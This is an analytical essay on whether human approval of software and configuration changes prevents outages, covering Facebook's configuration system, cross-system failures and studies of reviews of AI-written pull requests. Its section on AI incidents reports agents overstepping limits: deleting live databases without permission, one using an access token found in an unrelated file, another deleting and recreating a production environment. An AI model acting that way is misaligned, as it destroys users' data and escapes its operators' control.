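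DORA recommends keeping approval but having a colleague on the same team review each change, with support from automated tests. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* says one reason is that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. This fits premise 2, since a colleague is more likely than a committee to remember the deployed state. But DORA compared two styles of approval without measuring how many faults colleagues catch, so its results are better evidence about who should approve changes than about how effective approval is.

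*Management Plane Analytics* (2016) used a stronger method, a quasi-experimental design, to study a related question: how organisations manage their networks. In such a design, researchers try to compare similar cases when a true experiment is impossible. The study found that some practices operators thought unimportant had a large effect on network health. A similar study of approval could compare changes of the same size and type at the same firm, some of which went to a board and some of which didn't.

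### Facebook's configuration errors

By 2015 Facebook (now Meta) reviewed configuration changes as rigorously as code, and its engineers made thousands of them a day. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2015) describes four layers of protection. Automatic validators checked the new values, a colleague reviewed the change, and changes to user-facing parts of the site were tested in an isolated environment. The change then ran on live servers for about ten minutes in a staged release. A change that passed took about 10 seconds to process and another 4.5 seconds to reach hundreds of thousands of servers.

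Configuration changes nevertheless caused 16% of Facebook's service-level incidents, according to *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). This is a share of incidents, so it doesn't show how risky each change was. Configuration changes were far more frequent than code changes, and *Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?* (Surfing Complexity, 2021) suggests that they may turn up in so many outages simply because there are so many of them.

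The Facebook study divided the errors into three categories, which Ranković, Šiljić and colleagues (2024), in *Misconfiguration prevention and error cause detection for distributed-cloud applications*, set out:

- common errors, such as typing mistakes and values outside the permitted range
- subtle errors, whose effects are hard to foresee, such as slower responses
- valid changes that exposed a bug in other software

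*Configuration Testing* (2019) reports that valid changes accounted for 22% of the incidents caused by configuration. The new settings were correct, so a reviewer looking for a mistake in the diff would have found none.

The other 78% were errors in the settings themselves, which gives premise 2 mixed support. A typing mistake is visible in the diff, so a reviewer probably overlooked any that caused an incident. A subtle error is also in the diff, but its effect may depend on load or on other services, as with the shop's connection limit. Reviewers therefore could not have foreseen at least 22% of the incidents from the diff, and probably a good deal more.

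Sun and colleagues analyzed hundreds of configuration failures and report that trivial mistakes rarely caused them, which they credit to review and validation. If they are right, approval works fairly well on faults that people can see, and the failures that reach production look subtle partly because reviewers and validators have already removed the simple ones.

Two of their examples show what is left. In the database HBase, somebody changed a setting from 0.1 to 2, which slowed the database down. The value should have been between 0 and 1, but no code enforced this. In Hadoop, which stores and processes large amounts of data, somebody switched on a security check by changing "false" to "true". The change was legitimate, but it made Hadoop run code that contained an unknown bug. This fault was latent, because the failure appeared only when someone later refreshed a queue.

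The researchers adapted the systems' existing tests to run with the settings about to go live, instead of the values the tests normally assumed. The adapted tests detected 62 of 64 real failures. The information reviewers lacked was therefore often available before deployment, in the program and its tests, though not in the diff. Such tests would be less effective at catching faults that appear only under the load of a live service.

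In Meta's podcast episode *Configurations* (2026), two of its engineers say the system now works at a much larger scale, handling thousands to tens of thousands of changes an hour from people and automated programs combined. At that volume, people can't read every change carefully. Changes regularly reach every server within five seconds. Incidents occur almost every day, though staged releases and health checks catch many of them early.

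People can also ignore the automatic checks. In one case, an engineer tested a change that crashed every server it reached, assumed the failed health check was a false alarm, and tried again. A program that compared the repeated trials detected the pattern and warned the engineer to stop. Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, summarising the 2015 paper, describes an earlier case in which an engineer ignored a failed staged release and the change caused crashes.

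The staged release can miss some faults. The blog muratbuffalo (2016), in a review with the same title as the Facebook paper, asked whether short trials would catch slow problems such as memory leaks, in which a program gradually uses up a computer's memory. Meta's engineers acknowledge that some programs read a setting only when they start, so a trial can finish before the new value takes effect.

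### Failures between systems that each work correctly

Some outages have no faulty component for a reviewer to find. In *Fail through the Cracks* (2023), Tang, Bhandari and colleagues studied what they call cross-system interaction failures, in which two independently maintained systems each meet their own specification but fail when they work together. They read 55 public incident reports: 20 recent ones each from Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and all 15 detailed summaries that Amazon's cloud service had published. They judged that 11 (20%) were cross-system interaction failures. These outages lasted from 10 minutes to 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes.

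In one incident, the monitor for Google's system for identifying users was no longer registered, so a monitoring tool reported that the system was using no resources. The system that allocates resources treated the zero as the expected load and cut the allocation, causing an outage that affected YouTube and Gmail. Zero was a reasonable value for the tool to report and for the allocation system to accept.

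Incident reports rarely include code, so the researchers also randomly sampled 360 reports from seven widely used open-source systems and found 120 such failures. In one, the storage system HDFS recorded the size of compressed files as −1, while Spark, a data-processing program, stopped if a file's size was negative. A reviewer on either project could reasonably have approved that project's code.

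Of the 30 failures that involved configuration, 18 occurred because one system silently ignored or overrode a setting that should have applied. A reviewer may see the right value in the diff, with no sign that another system will discard it.

The 20% is a share of severe incidents, not of approved changes, and some of the mismatches may have existed for years before anything triggered them. It also doesn't measure how often the diff lacks the relevant information, because Tang and colleagues excluded two kinds of outage in which that information can also lie outside the diff: those in which one system failed and another didn't cope, and those in which systems competed for the same hardware.

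Testing could have exposed most of these failures in advance. In 89 of the 120 open-source cases something crashed, so a test that ran the two systems together could have revealed the problem without anyone specifying what to look for. Such tests may have been rare. The researchers found that only 6% of Spark's integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together, also ran the other systems that Spark depends on. Those tests used fixed versions of the other systems, and a company might have deployed different ones.

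## Incidents in which AI proposed or prompted the change

Almost all the outages and studies so far concern changes that people wrote. Incidents involving AI are much rarer, and in many of them nobody approved anything. They differ in what the person did before the harm:

- approved something an AI system had produced, such as an edit or a command
- acted on an AI system's advice
- gave an agent standing permission to make changes without asking each time
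- did nothing relevant, because the agent never asked

An incident is evidence about human approval only if a person approved the AI's output or acted on its advice, because only then did someone have the chance to judge the specific change. Incidents in which the AI acted under standing permission, or without permission, show what can happen when no one approves the specific change.

| Incident | What the person did | Does it test approval? |
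|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Told the agent to change no code without permission | No |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Reportedly let an agent make changes with the engineer's own permissions | No |
| DataTalks.Club, 26 February 2026 | Agreed when an agent proposed a destructive command | Yes |
| Amazon's online shop, 2 March 2026 | Followed an AI tool's advice | Yes |
| Amazon's online shop, 5 March 2026 | Skipped the approval process | No, and Amazon's account leaves AI out of it |
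| PocketOS, April 2026 | Gave the agent an unrelated task | No |

### A deletion that a person agreed to

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering. On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live systems behind the community's course platform, along with two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev describes the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* and in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* He teaches Terraform, the tool involved, so he was better placed than most people to judge what the agent proposed.

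Terraform creates and deletes cloud resources such as databases and servers. It records the resources it manages in a state file, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed there. The command can therefore remove a few unwanted duplicates or a business's entire infrastructure, depending on which state file is in the folder.

1. Grigorev was setting up a second website and decided to add it to the platform's existing Terraform setup, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised keeping the two apart, and he overruled it.
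2. He was working on a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform assumed that nothing existed yet and planned to create about a hundred resources, where he expected five or six. He saw that this was wrong and stopped the agent, which had already created some of them.
3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied his old Terraform folder to the new laptop and told the agent about it. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with the one that listed the live systems. Grigorev didn't notice.
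4. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates one at a time. This seemed logical to him, so he let it run.

The command deleted the database, the network and the servers. The automatic backups disappeared too, because AWS, Amazon's cloud service, deletes them with the database. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

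It is debatable whether he approved the command. He had switched off Claude Code's permission prompts, so the agent did not have to wait for an answer. In his own post he says he didn't stop it, while Rootly's summary says he approved it. Either way, he read the proposal, thought about it and accepted it. A prompt would probably have made no difference, since he found the agent's reasoning sound.

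Grigorev caught one fault that evening when he saw a long list of resources that Terraform was about to create. He missed another when he had only a command and a plausible reason for it. Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for the user to type "yes", but his timeline describes the command as auto-approved, an option that skips this confirmation. He would very likely have stopped if he had seen the live database on such a list. The case supports premise 2, since the danger lay in a file that the proposal did not mention. It also suggests that approval works better when the person sees a change's effects.

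This was a one-person project, so Grigorev both instructed the agent and was its only reviewer. A colleague might have asked which state file was in use, or might have found the proposal as logical as he did. He has since stopped agents from running Terraform commands, and he reads every plan himself. He also added deletion protection and a separate set of backups, and he told Rootly that in any serious system the agent should have no access to live data.

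By contrast, Jason Lemkin had told Replit's coding agent not to change any code without permission before it deleted a live database in July 2025, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). In April 2026, an agent working on a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database without asking anyone, according to the company's founder in Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

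### Amazon's December outage: a tool or a permission?

In mid-December 2025, an AWS system that shows customers their spending was down for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (Rosner-Uddin, 2026, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*). According to GeekWire, a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

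Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. In its view, the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action.

The newspaper also reported a second outage. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in the company.

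The two accounts of the December incident can both be true. The newspaper's sources describe what Kiro did, while Amazon explains why Kiro was able to do it, without mentioning the action itself. Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people before it can push a change, according to *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but might not have, because deleting and rebuilding a live system is a drastic way to make a small repair.

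The two-person rule existed but didn't apply to this change, so no reviewer saw it. The outage therefore can't show that reviewers miss faults in AI changes. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, so the company evidently thought a second person would help. That review covers who or what may access the systems, not whether a particular change is safe.

### Advice from an outdated wiki

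Business Insider reported that a fault in Amazon's online shop on 2 March 2026 lost the company nearly 120,000 orders, and that an internal review named Q, Amazon's AI assistant, as a primary contributor. Amazon says that only one of its recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon describes the cause as "unrelated to AI" and adds that its systems let the engineers' error spread further than it should have.

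Amazon doesn't give the incident's date in its statement, but the description fits 2 March. If it is the same incident, both accounts describe an AI tool giving bad advice and a person acting on it, but they differ on whether that makes AI a cause. Amazon's point that AI wrote no code matters little here, because deciding whether to follow an AI recommendation is much the same task as deciding whether to merge an AI edit.

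An engineer without an AI tool might have made the same mistake after reading the same wiki page, but might also have noticed an old date or the name of a system that no longer existed. If the tool passed on its conclusion without these clues, the engineer had less evidence that the page was outdated. Amazon does not say what the tool displayed. The incident does weaken the hope that AI reviewers can make up for what a diff omits by reading the documentation, because documentation can describe a deployed state that has since changed.

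There is also a dispute about how far AI contributed to other outages at Amazon's shop, which the company discussed at a meeting on 10 March. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by Ars Technica. The newspaper saw two versions of the note, and someone had removed the reference to AI before the meeting, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the reference was removed because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. Amazon says the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims. It also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, although it reportedly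 put important systems under stricter review rules for 90 days.

### The outage that skipped approval

The most expensive of these outages may have had nothing to do with AI. On 5 March Amazon's shop reportedly lost 6.3 million orders after someone made a change without going through the formal approval process. Roytburg reports that for about six hours shoppers could not check out or see their account information and product prices. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools, so if the bad advice was part of the 2 March incident, the 5 March outage did not involve them.

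Nobody approved the change before this outage, so the outage isn't an example of approval failing. If anything, it gives modest support for having an approval process, because a reviewer would have had a chance to object. But nobody has shown that a reviewer would have seen the fault, and even a careful one might have approved a plausible diff.

The outage is better evidence for limiting what one operator can do. Amazon had an approval process, but it worked only when people chose to follow it, because a change could reach the live shop without approval. Once live, the change could harm a large part of the business. Deployment tools that enforced approval would have prevented people from bypassing the process, but they would not have limited the harm from a faulty change that had been approved.

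Reviewing changes and limiting how many customers they reach each reduce losses, and the effects multiply. Suppose that each faulty change that reaches all customers loses 6 million orders. If reviewers stop half of the faulty changes, the average loss per faulty change falls to 3 million. If instead the tools confine any one operator's change to a tenth of customers until someone has checked it, the average loss falls to 600,000. With both, it falls to 300,000. In this example the limit reduces losses more than review does, but adding review to the limit still halves them.

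### Fixes for flaws that AI found

In November 2026, AI may have contributed to outages without proposing the changes that caused them. Within about a week, failures hit Apple's iCloud, Microsoft 365, US air traffic control, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the classified network of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Washington Sun, citing three unnamed people, reported that bank executives and the NSA then privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws AI had found were to blame. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that The Next Web had not verified the Sun's report.

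Several people have since made similar statements on the record, most directly Brian Moynihan, chief executive of Bank of America, who blamed recent banking glitches on real-time AI cybersecurity patching (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on 17 November, in what he called a preliminary view, that AI's speed at finding flaws was pressing organisations to patch them "often all at once" (Gatz, 2026, *Banks, Flights, Spy Networks*). An unnamed spokesperson for Warner's team went further and linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages (Forlini, 2026, *A failure of implementation*). Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, spoke only of new technology "on top of really old computer systems" (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It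 Was AI*).

The organisations' own first explanations, which Gatz lists, were narrower. JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug, the NSA cited scheduled maintenance, and the aviation regulator cited new routers. Microsoft said that its outage was not related to AI, which fits its later account of a dormant defect. A security patch can introduce a software bug, and scheduled maintenance often consists of installing patches, so the bank's and the NSA's explanations are consistent with the private accounts but do not confirm them. The routers were part of an upgrade from copper to fibre and are harder to fit to the theory.

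Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that there was so far no indication that the outages were related, according to Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). This is compatible with Moynihan's explanation, because hurried patching can cause separate failures at two banks.

No one has published who approved which patch, what the approver saw or how long they had. Nor has anyone established that AI wrote the patches rather than only finding the flaws. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". This is almost exactly premise 2, but there is no sign in the article that Shah had seen any of these approvals. Forlini writes that it is unclear what information the approvers had from their AI tools.

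The November outages are more relevant to premise 3, because they suggest a second way AI can increase the number of changes. Chen and Stratton measured the extra pull requests that come from AI writing code, but AI that finds flaws also creates urgent work, even at organisations that don't use AI to write code. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, about eight times the roughly 170 fixed a year earlier. The number of approvals probably rose less, because a customer installs many of these fixes as one package, but larger packages have the same drawbacks as the large releases that DORA warns about.

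There may also be less time for testing. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, "often without the full testing cycle". Some organisations have responded by adding people. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing flaws that an Anthropic model had exposed, according to a CNBC report that Forlini cites. Contractors can do much of the fixing and testing, but they are unlikely to know what is deployed as well as the bank's own engineers.

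### The security cost of waiting

If hurried patches cause outages, giving reviewers and testers more time could help, but each day of delay leaves a known flaw open to attack. In an interview with Forlini, Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares patching to repairing a cracked bridge. Closing the bridge disrupts traffic, but a collapse would be worse. On this view, some outages are worth accepting until organisations have worked through the backlog of old flaws.

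Attackers also use AI tools. According to Gatz, the FBI warned in November that criminals and state-aligned hackers had been using one since August, and that some of the attacks had gained privileged access in under three hours. The three hours run from the start of an attack, not from the publication of a flaw, but a two-day review still gives attackers time for many attempts.

Attackers use only a small share of the flaws that become public. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck told Reuters that researchers and companies had disclosed about 100,000 flaws in 2026 and that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. The true share is probably higher, because some attacks go unnoticed and attackers have had little time to use the most recent flaws. Even so, most fixes could probably wait a few days without harm, but it is hard to know which ones.

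Suppose a bank can install a patch today with a 3% chance of causing an outage, or spend three days on testing and review and cut the chance to 1%, and that a break-in would cost 20 times as much as an outage. Waiting avoids 0.02 outages on average, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during those three days through the flaw the patch fixes is below 0.1% (0.02 ÷ 20). If attackers are already using the flaw against other banks, the chance is surely higher, and the bank should patch at once. If the flaw is in an internal system that outsiders can't easily reach, waiting is probably better.

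A fixed approval delay for all changes is therefore a poor rule for security fixes. Chen and Stratton found that approval already takes longer at firms that have adopted coding agents, and if urgent fixes wait in the same queue as other changes, known flaws stay open longer. Skipping the checks is also risky, as Cloudflare found in December 2025, when an urgent security change led to an outage. That mistake did not depend on AI, but if AI finds more urgent flaws, engineers will have to choose more often between waiting for approval and skipping checks.

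### Few outages traced to AI-written code

Organisations have publicly traced very few outages to AI-written code, and none of the incidents above is a confirmed example. Amazon denies that AI-written code played any part in the outages at its shop. At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the agents caused the damage by running commands that deleted live resources. Nobody has said who or what wrote the patches of November 2026.

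Where AI writes a large share of the code but almost no outages are attributed to it, it is more likely that companies don't record or publish AI's part than that AI had none. The low count therefore doesn't show that AI-written code is safe. Suppose AI writes half of all changes at a group of companies, and its changes fail as often as human ones. If those companies have ten outages from faulty changes, about five should involve AI-written ones, and the chance that none does is about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰).

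Such gaps have ordinary causes. If an engineer accepts an agent's edit and submits it under their own name, the edit history may show only the engineer. An investigator who wants to prevent the next outage may care more about a missing test than about who wrote the line. A count of outages caused by AI-written code also leaves out those that began with AI advice or an agent's command.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. GeekWire points out that stories of AI-caused outages are particularly unwelcome to Amazon because it sells AI coding tools to its cloud customers. "User error" is often a fair description, because somebody nearly always set the permission or accepted the advice. But a company that always blames only that person will never count an outage against AI. Newspapers make the opposite error if they always blame only the tool.

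Some factors inflate the count. A database deletion gets far more attention when an AI agent did it. One reader of Grigorev's post asked whether he had also written a post when he wiped a server by hand. Public trackers can also preserve early versions of stories. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, records significant data loss, but Tom's Hardware reports that the hosting company later recovered the data.

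Even a complete list of AI-related outages wouldn't be enough to calculate how often AI-proposed changes fail. Companies would also have to publish how many AI-proposed changes they deployed without trouble, and how many human-proposed ones, so that the two failure rates could be compared.

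## Records of how people review AI-written changes

The records in public code repositories come closest to those needed for comparing failure rates. On GitHub, the largest site for open-source software, anyone can see who opened a pull request, who commented on it, whether the project merged it and how people later edited the code.

Most of the 2026 studies draw on AIDev, a dataset of more than 932,000 GitHub pull requests. They often include only projects with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks), which leaves about 33,600 requests from five coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Cognition's Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Because these studies share a dataset and its flaws, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between studies of separate samples would be. Most of the requests date from the first half of 2025, so the findings may not hold for the agents people use now.

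### Whether anyone looks

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. Only AI reviewers commented on another 23%, and people took part in the remaining 16%.

The lack of recorded reviews comes mostly from where the agents were working, rather than from neglect of AI work in particular. The researchers could compare 9,616 of the agents' requests with human-written requests from the same repositories. In those repositories, 29% of the agents' requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. In the other repositories, 74% of the agents' requests had no recorded review, but there are no comparable figures for human-written requests.

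A maintainer can inspect a change carefully and merge it without commenting, but some requests were merged too quickly to allow much inspection. Projects merged 28.3% of agents' requests within a minute, according to *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026). Codex wrote about 98% of these. Their median size was 68 changed lines, which a person could barely skim in a minute, but whoever gave Codex the task may have read the result inside the tool before opening the request. If so, the person who asked for the change also approved it, and no second person saw it.

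The instant merges changed critical configuration files less often than other requests did (7.1% against 18.4%), so people may have been somewhat more careful with those files. Still, nearly 700 instant merges changed them.

### Reading the code or steering the agent

People were as likely to take part in reviewing agent-written requests as human-written ones, but their comments differed. In the repositories that Duma and colleagues could compare, 26% of human comments on agent-written requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on human-written requests. Excluding these instructions and similar commands to other automated tools, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent-written request and 0.74 per human-written one.

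Both numbers include remarks such as "thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me), so neither measures close reading. Part of the gap may also come from authors' replies to reviewers, which count as human comments only when the author is human. Steering an agent sometimes involves finding a fault, as when a reviewer tells it to handle an empty input, but a reviewer who tells it to fix a failed check may have read only the name of the check.

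The number of review rounds is no better as a measure of care. Conversations about AI-written code averaged about 1.97 rounds, 11.8% more than the 1.76 for human-written code, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026). But two thirds of the conversations about AI-written code continued after the first human review, with the agent taking part. An agent that answers every remark lengthens the conversation whether or not the reviewer examined the code more carefully. The first human review led to a related code change without further exchanges in 47.6% of conversations about human-written code, but in only 17.5% of those about AI-written code.

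In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 364 merged agent-written pull requests by hand, from a set that excluded requests without human comments. In 79.1% of them, they saw neither a round of feedback and revision nor an edit by the reviewer. In 15.4% they saw one or the other, and the rest were unclear. When reviewers stepped in, they commonly dealt with missing tests, test settings or the project's conventions, and less often with what the code was meant to do.

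Of 167 merged requests from Codex, 165 showed no revision, while reviewers sent back or edited 29 of 49 from Copilot. An average across all agents therefore depends heavily on which product supplied most of the sample. The difference may have arisen because people gave Codex easier tasks, or because the projects that used Copilot had stricter habits.

### What a refusal shows

Most agents get a smaller share of their pull requests merged than people do. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) estimated merge rates for 489 popular Python projects. After adjustment for repository and period, the agents' rates ranged from 43% for Devin to 84% for Claude Code. The unadjusted rate for human-written requests was about 85%.

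The extra refusals cannot all be counted as faults that reviewers caught. Peralta and colleagues examined 353 refused requests and found clear evidence that the agent had failed in 36% of them. That figure overstates what reviewers caught, because it includes requests that failed automated tests. Another 31% were refused for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, such as someone having already submitted the same change. For the remaining 33%, nobody had left a reason.

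*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two studies that seem to disagree about why AI-written changes are refused. Ehsani and colleagues attribute most refusals to reviewers abandoning the request, duplicate requests, and failed builds or tests. In the other study, functional failures were the most common problem among refused requests that had review comments. Both may be right. Maintainers have little to explain when they close a duplicate but often describe a fault when they find one, so refusals with comments will involve faults more often.

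### Bugs after merging

The best comparison of later bugs comes from Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, who took 2,275 merged agent-written requests and 2,275 merged human-written ones. They divided the time between the first and last agent-written request in each repository into quarters, and drew as many human-written requests as agent-written ones from each quarter.

To find bugs, the researchers used a standard method called SZZ, which searches for edits whose descriptions contain words such as "fix" or "crash", then identifies the earlier edits that introduced the repaired lines. In every quarter, SZZ traced bugs to a smaller share of the agents' requests than of the humans' requests. The difference was statistically significant only in the fourth quarter (p = 0.021), and even then the effect was negligible (0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1).

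This is good evidence that merged AI code is not far buggier than human code in such projects, but the method is too rough to rule out a moderate difference. In an earlier test that the researchers cite, the tool they used flagged 67% of the edits that had caused bugs, and only 39% of the edits it flagged had caused one. Suppose that 10% of human-written requests and 15% of agent-written ones introduce a bug. If those error rates hold for the human-written requests, and the tool wrongly flags harmless requests equally often in both groups, it will flag about 17% of the human-written requests and 20% of the agent-written ones. The agents' true rate would be 50% higher, but their measured rate would be only about a sixth higher. The researchers tested each quarter separately, with an average of about 570 requests in each group, and a gap that small would usually not be statistically significant.

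SZZ is weakest on the faults that matter most to premise 2. When a harmless-looking change exposes an older weakness, engineers often repair the older code, so SZZ traces the fault to whoever wrote that code. If Cloudflare's engineers had repaired the database query behind the November 2025 outage, SZZ would have traced the fault to the query's author rather than to the permission change.

The comparison may favour the agents for two reasons. Developers used them mainly for documentation, dependency updates and tests, which carry less risk than new features, and the researchers did not match requests by task. The researchers also compared only merged requests. In the full sample, projects merged 77% of the agents' requests and about 85% of the human ones. If reviewers rejected the worst of the agents' work, the agents' requests may have contained more bugs than the human ones before review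 removed the difference. That would be evidence that review works, at least for ordinary bugs.

Reverts, in which developers undo a change, are a more direct sign of regret. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed merged requests for 90 days.

| Author | Merged requests followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 3,000 | 11.5% |
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
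| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only the figures for Codex and Devin differ significantly from the human rate. The agents' combined rate is about 7.7%, but this mostly reflects Codex, which supplied three quarters of the requests.

The result for Codex is also less impressive than it looks. The human requests came from 810 repositories, and at least 8,000 of the Codex requests came from other repositories, where developers may revert changes less often. Kraishan identified reverts by taking the file each request changed most and searching the descriptions of later edits to it. As described, this method could also count reverts of someone else's changes to the same file, which may help explain the high human rate. As Kraishan acknowledges, users choose which agent to use and for what, so differences between agents partly reflect their different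 tasks.

According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), Rahman and Shihab found that developers modify agent-written code less often than human-written code, but that the modifications are more often corrections. Developers may leave agents' code alone because it works, or because they are reluctant to change code that nobody on the project wrote.

### Infrastructure changes

Open-source projects are a poor proxy for a worldwide service because merging a change to a shared library usually doesn't affect running systems until someone releases a new version and others install it. A fault can therefore show up slowly and in few places, whereas the shop's new limit reached 400 servers in half a minute.

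*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) covers changes more like those behind the large outages. Its sample contains 349,156 pull requests that edited infrastructure as code, the text files from which tools such as Terraform build servers, networks and access rules. The pull requests came from 49,241 repositories and date from January 2025 to May 2026, so the sample is also more recent than AIDev's.

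One study distinguished agents openly named in a request from "silent" agents, which leave traces only in the edit history, such as a line crediting the tool. Excluding conventional automation such as update bots, 12.3% of the requests that appeared to be human contained such traces. If the human samples in the other studies also include AI-written work, any real difference between people and agents will look smaller than it is.

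Projects merged 87.4% of the silent agents' requests and 78.9% of the human ones. Within the same repository, however, the silent agents' requests were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged. Both results can be true if developers use agents most in repositories that merge nearly everything. Requests from openly named agents were 8.4 points less likely to be merged than human requests for the same type of change in the same repository. Reviewers may be stricter when they know an agent wrote a change, but openly named agents may also work with less human help and produce worse changes.

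To compare quality, the researchers matched 2,645 agent-written Terraform requests with human-written ones from the same repository, at most 90 days apart. They looked for six warning signs in the files, such as oversized machines and very large configuration files. Of the agents' requests, 10.4% introduced at least one warning sign, compared with 10.3% of the human-written requests.

Most of these signs concern wasted resources, so the result has little bearing on outages. One of the most common signs is more relevant, a configuration that does not keep Terraform's state file in shared remote storage. The deletion at DataTalks.Club began when Grigorev left that file on an old laptop. Both people and agents evidently set up projects without shared remote storage for the file.

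Changes that delete or replace a database would be more informative, but they are rare. Barrak and colleagues treat their results on such changes as tentative because only three of the 240 sampled requests they used to check their labels were destructive in this sense.

None of these studies follows an infrastructure change into production. Barrak and colleagues record whether a project merged a request and what the files looked like, but not whether anyone applied the configuration or how it affected a running system. The other studies' closest measure of an outage is a later revert or repair to the code. These results could therefore miss an hour-long outage caused by an agent's merged change.

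### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers describe themselves as stricter than the repository records suggest. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and *Plausible Is Not Enough* evidently report the same survey, since both have the same four authors and 239 respondents from the same countries with the same experience. Of these respondents, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written requests less than human-written ones. If they could not verify part of a change in the time available, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written request until the doubt was resolved, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

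The gap was largest for edits that reorganise code without changing what it does. If the automated tests passed, 52.3% of respondents would probably accept such an edit from a person without asking for more explanation, compared with 19.7% for an edit from an AI. The question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently, so the researchers treat the gap as an upper limit. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 8.4% and 5.4%, because most respondents wanted an explanation whoever wrote it.

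These answers are hard to reconcile with the 79.1% of merged requests that showed no revision. People may overstate how careful they are. Or they may be describing the projects they know, while a few products and permissive repositories dominate the public records. A reviewer can also be strict without leaving a record, for example by running the change on their own computer, finding no fault and merging it.

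The survey also suggests why reviews are slow. Among the respondents, 77.8% said they had more requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 13.4% said they now review the AI-written ones last. Most (64.9%) would put off or skip a request with a vague, generic description. Kraishan found that requests from Claude Code waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents. Claude Code's requests were also about eight times as long. A long wait for a first review shows that nobody had started reviewing, so it isn't evidence that a reviewer was taking care.

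### Failure rates and volume inside companies

In Chen and Stratton's records, approval took 56.1% longer after firms adopted coding agents, but review labour per request rose by only about 6% (total labour rose 43.4% and requests rose 35.7%). Requests therefore probably spent most of the extra time waiting in a backlog rather than being reviewed more carefully. Labour per line of code hardly changed, which suggests that reviewers at these firms had not begun to skim.

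The same records give some evidence on whether AI changes fail more often or firms just make more of them. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, while the number of requests rose by more than a third. Bugs per request therefore probably didn't rise, unless bugs in the new code take longer to appear or developers report fewer of those they find. Serious outages are much rarer than bugs and could follow a different pattern.

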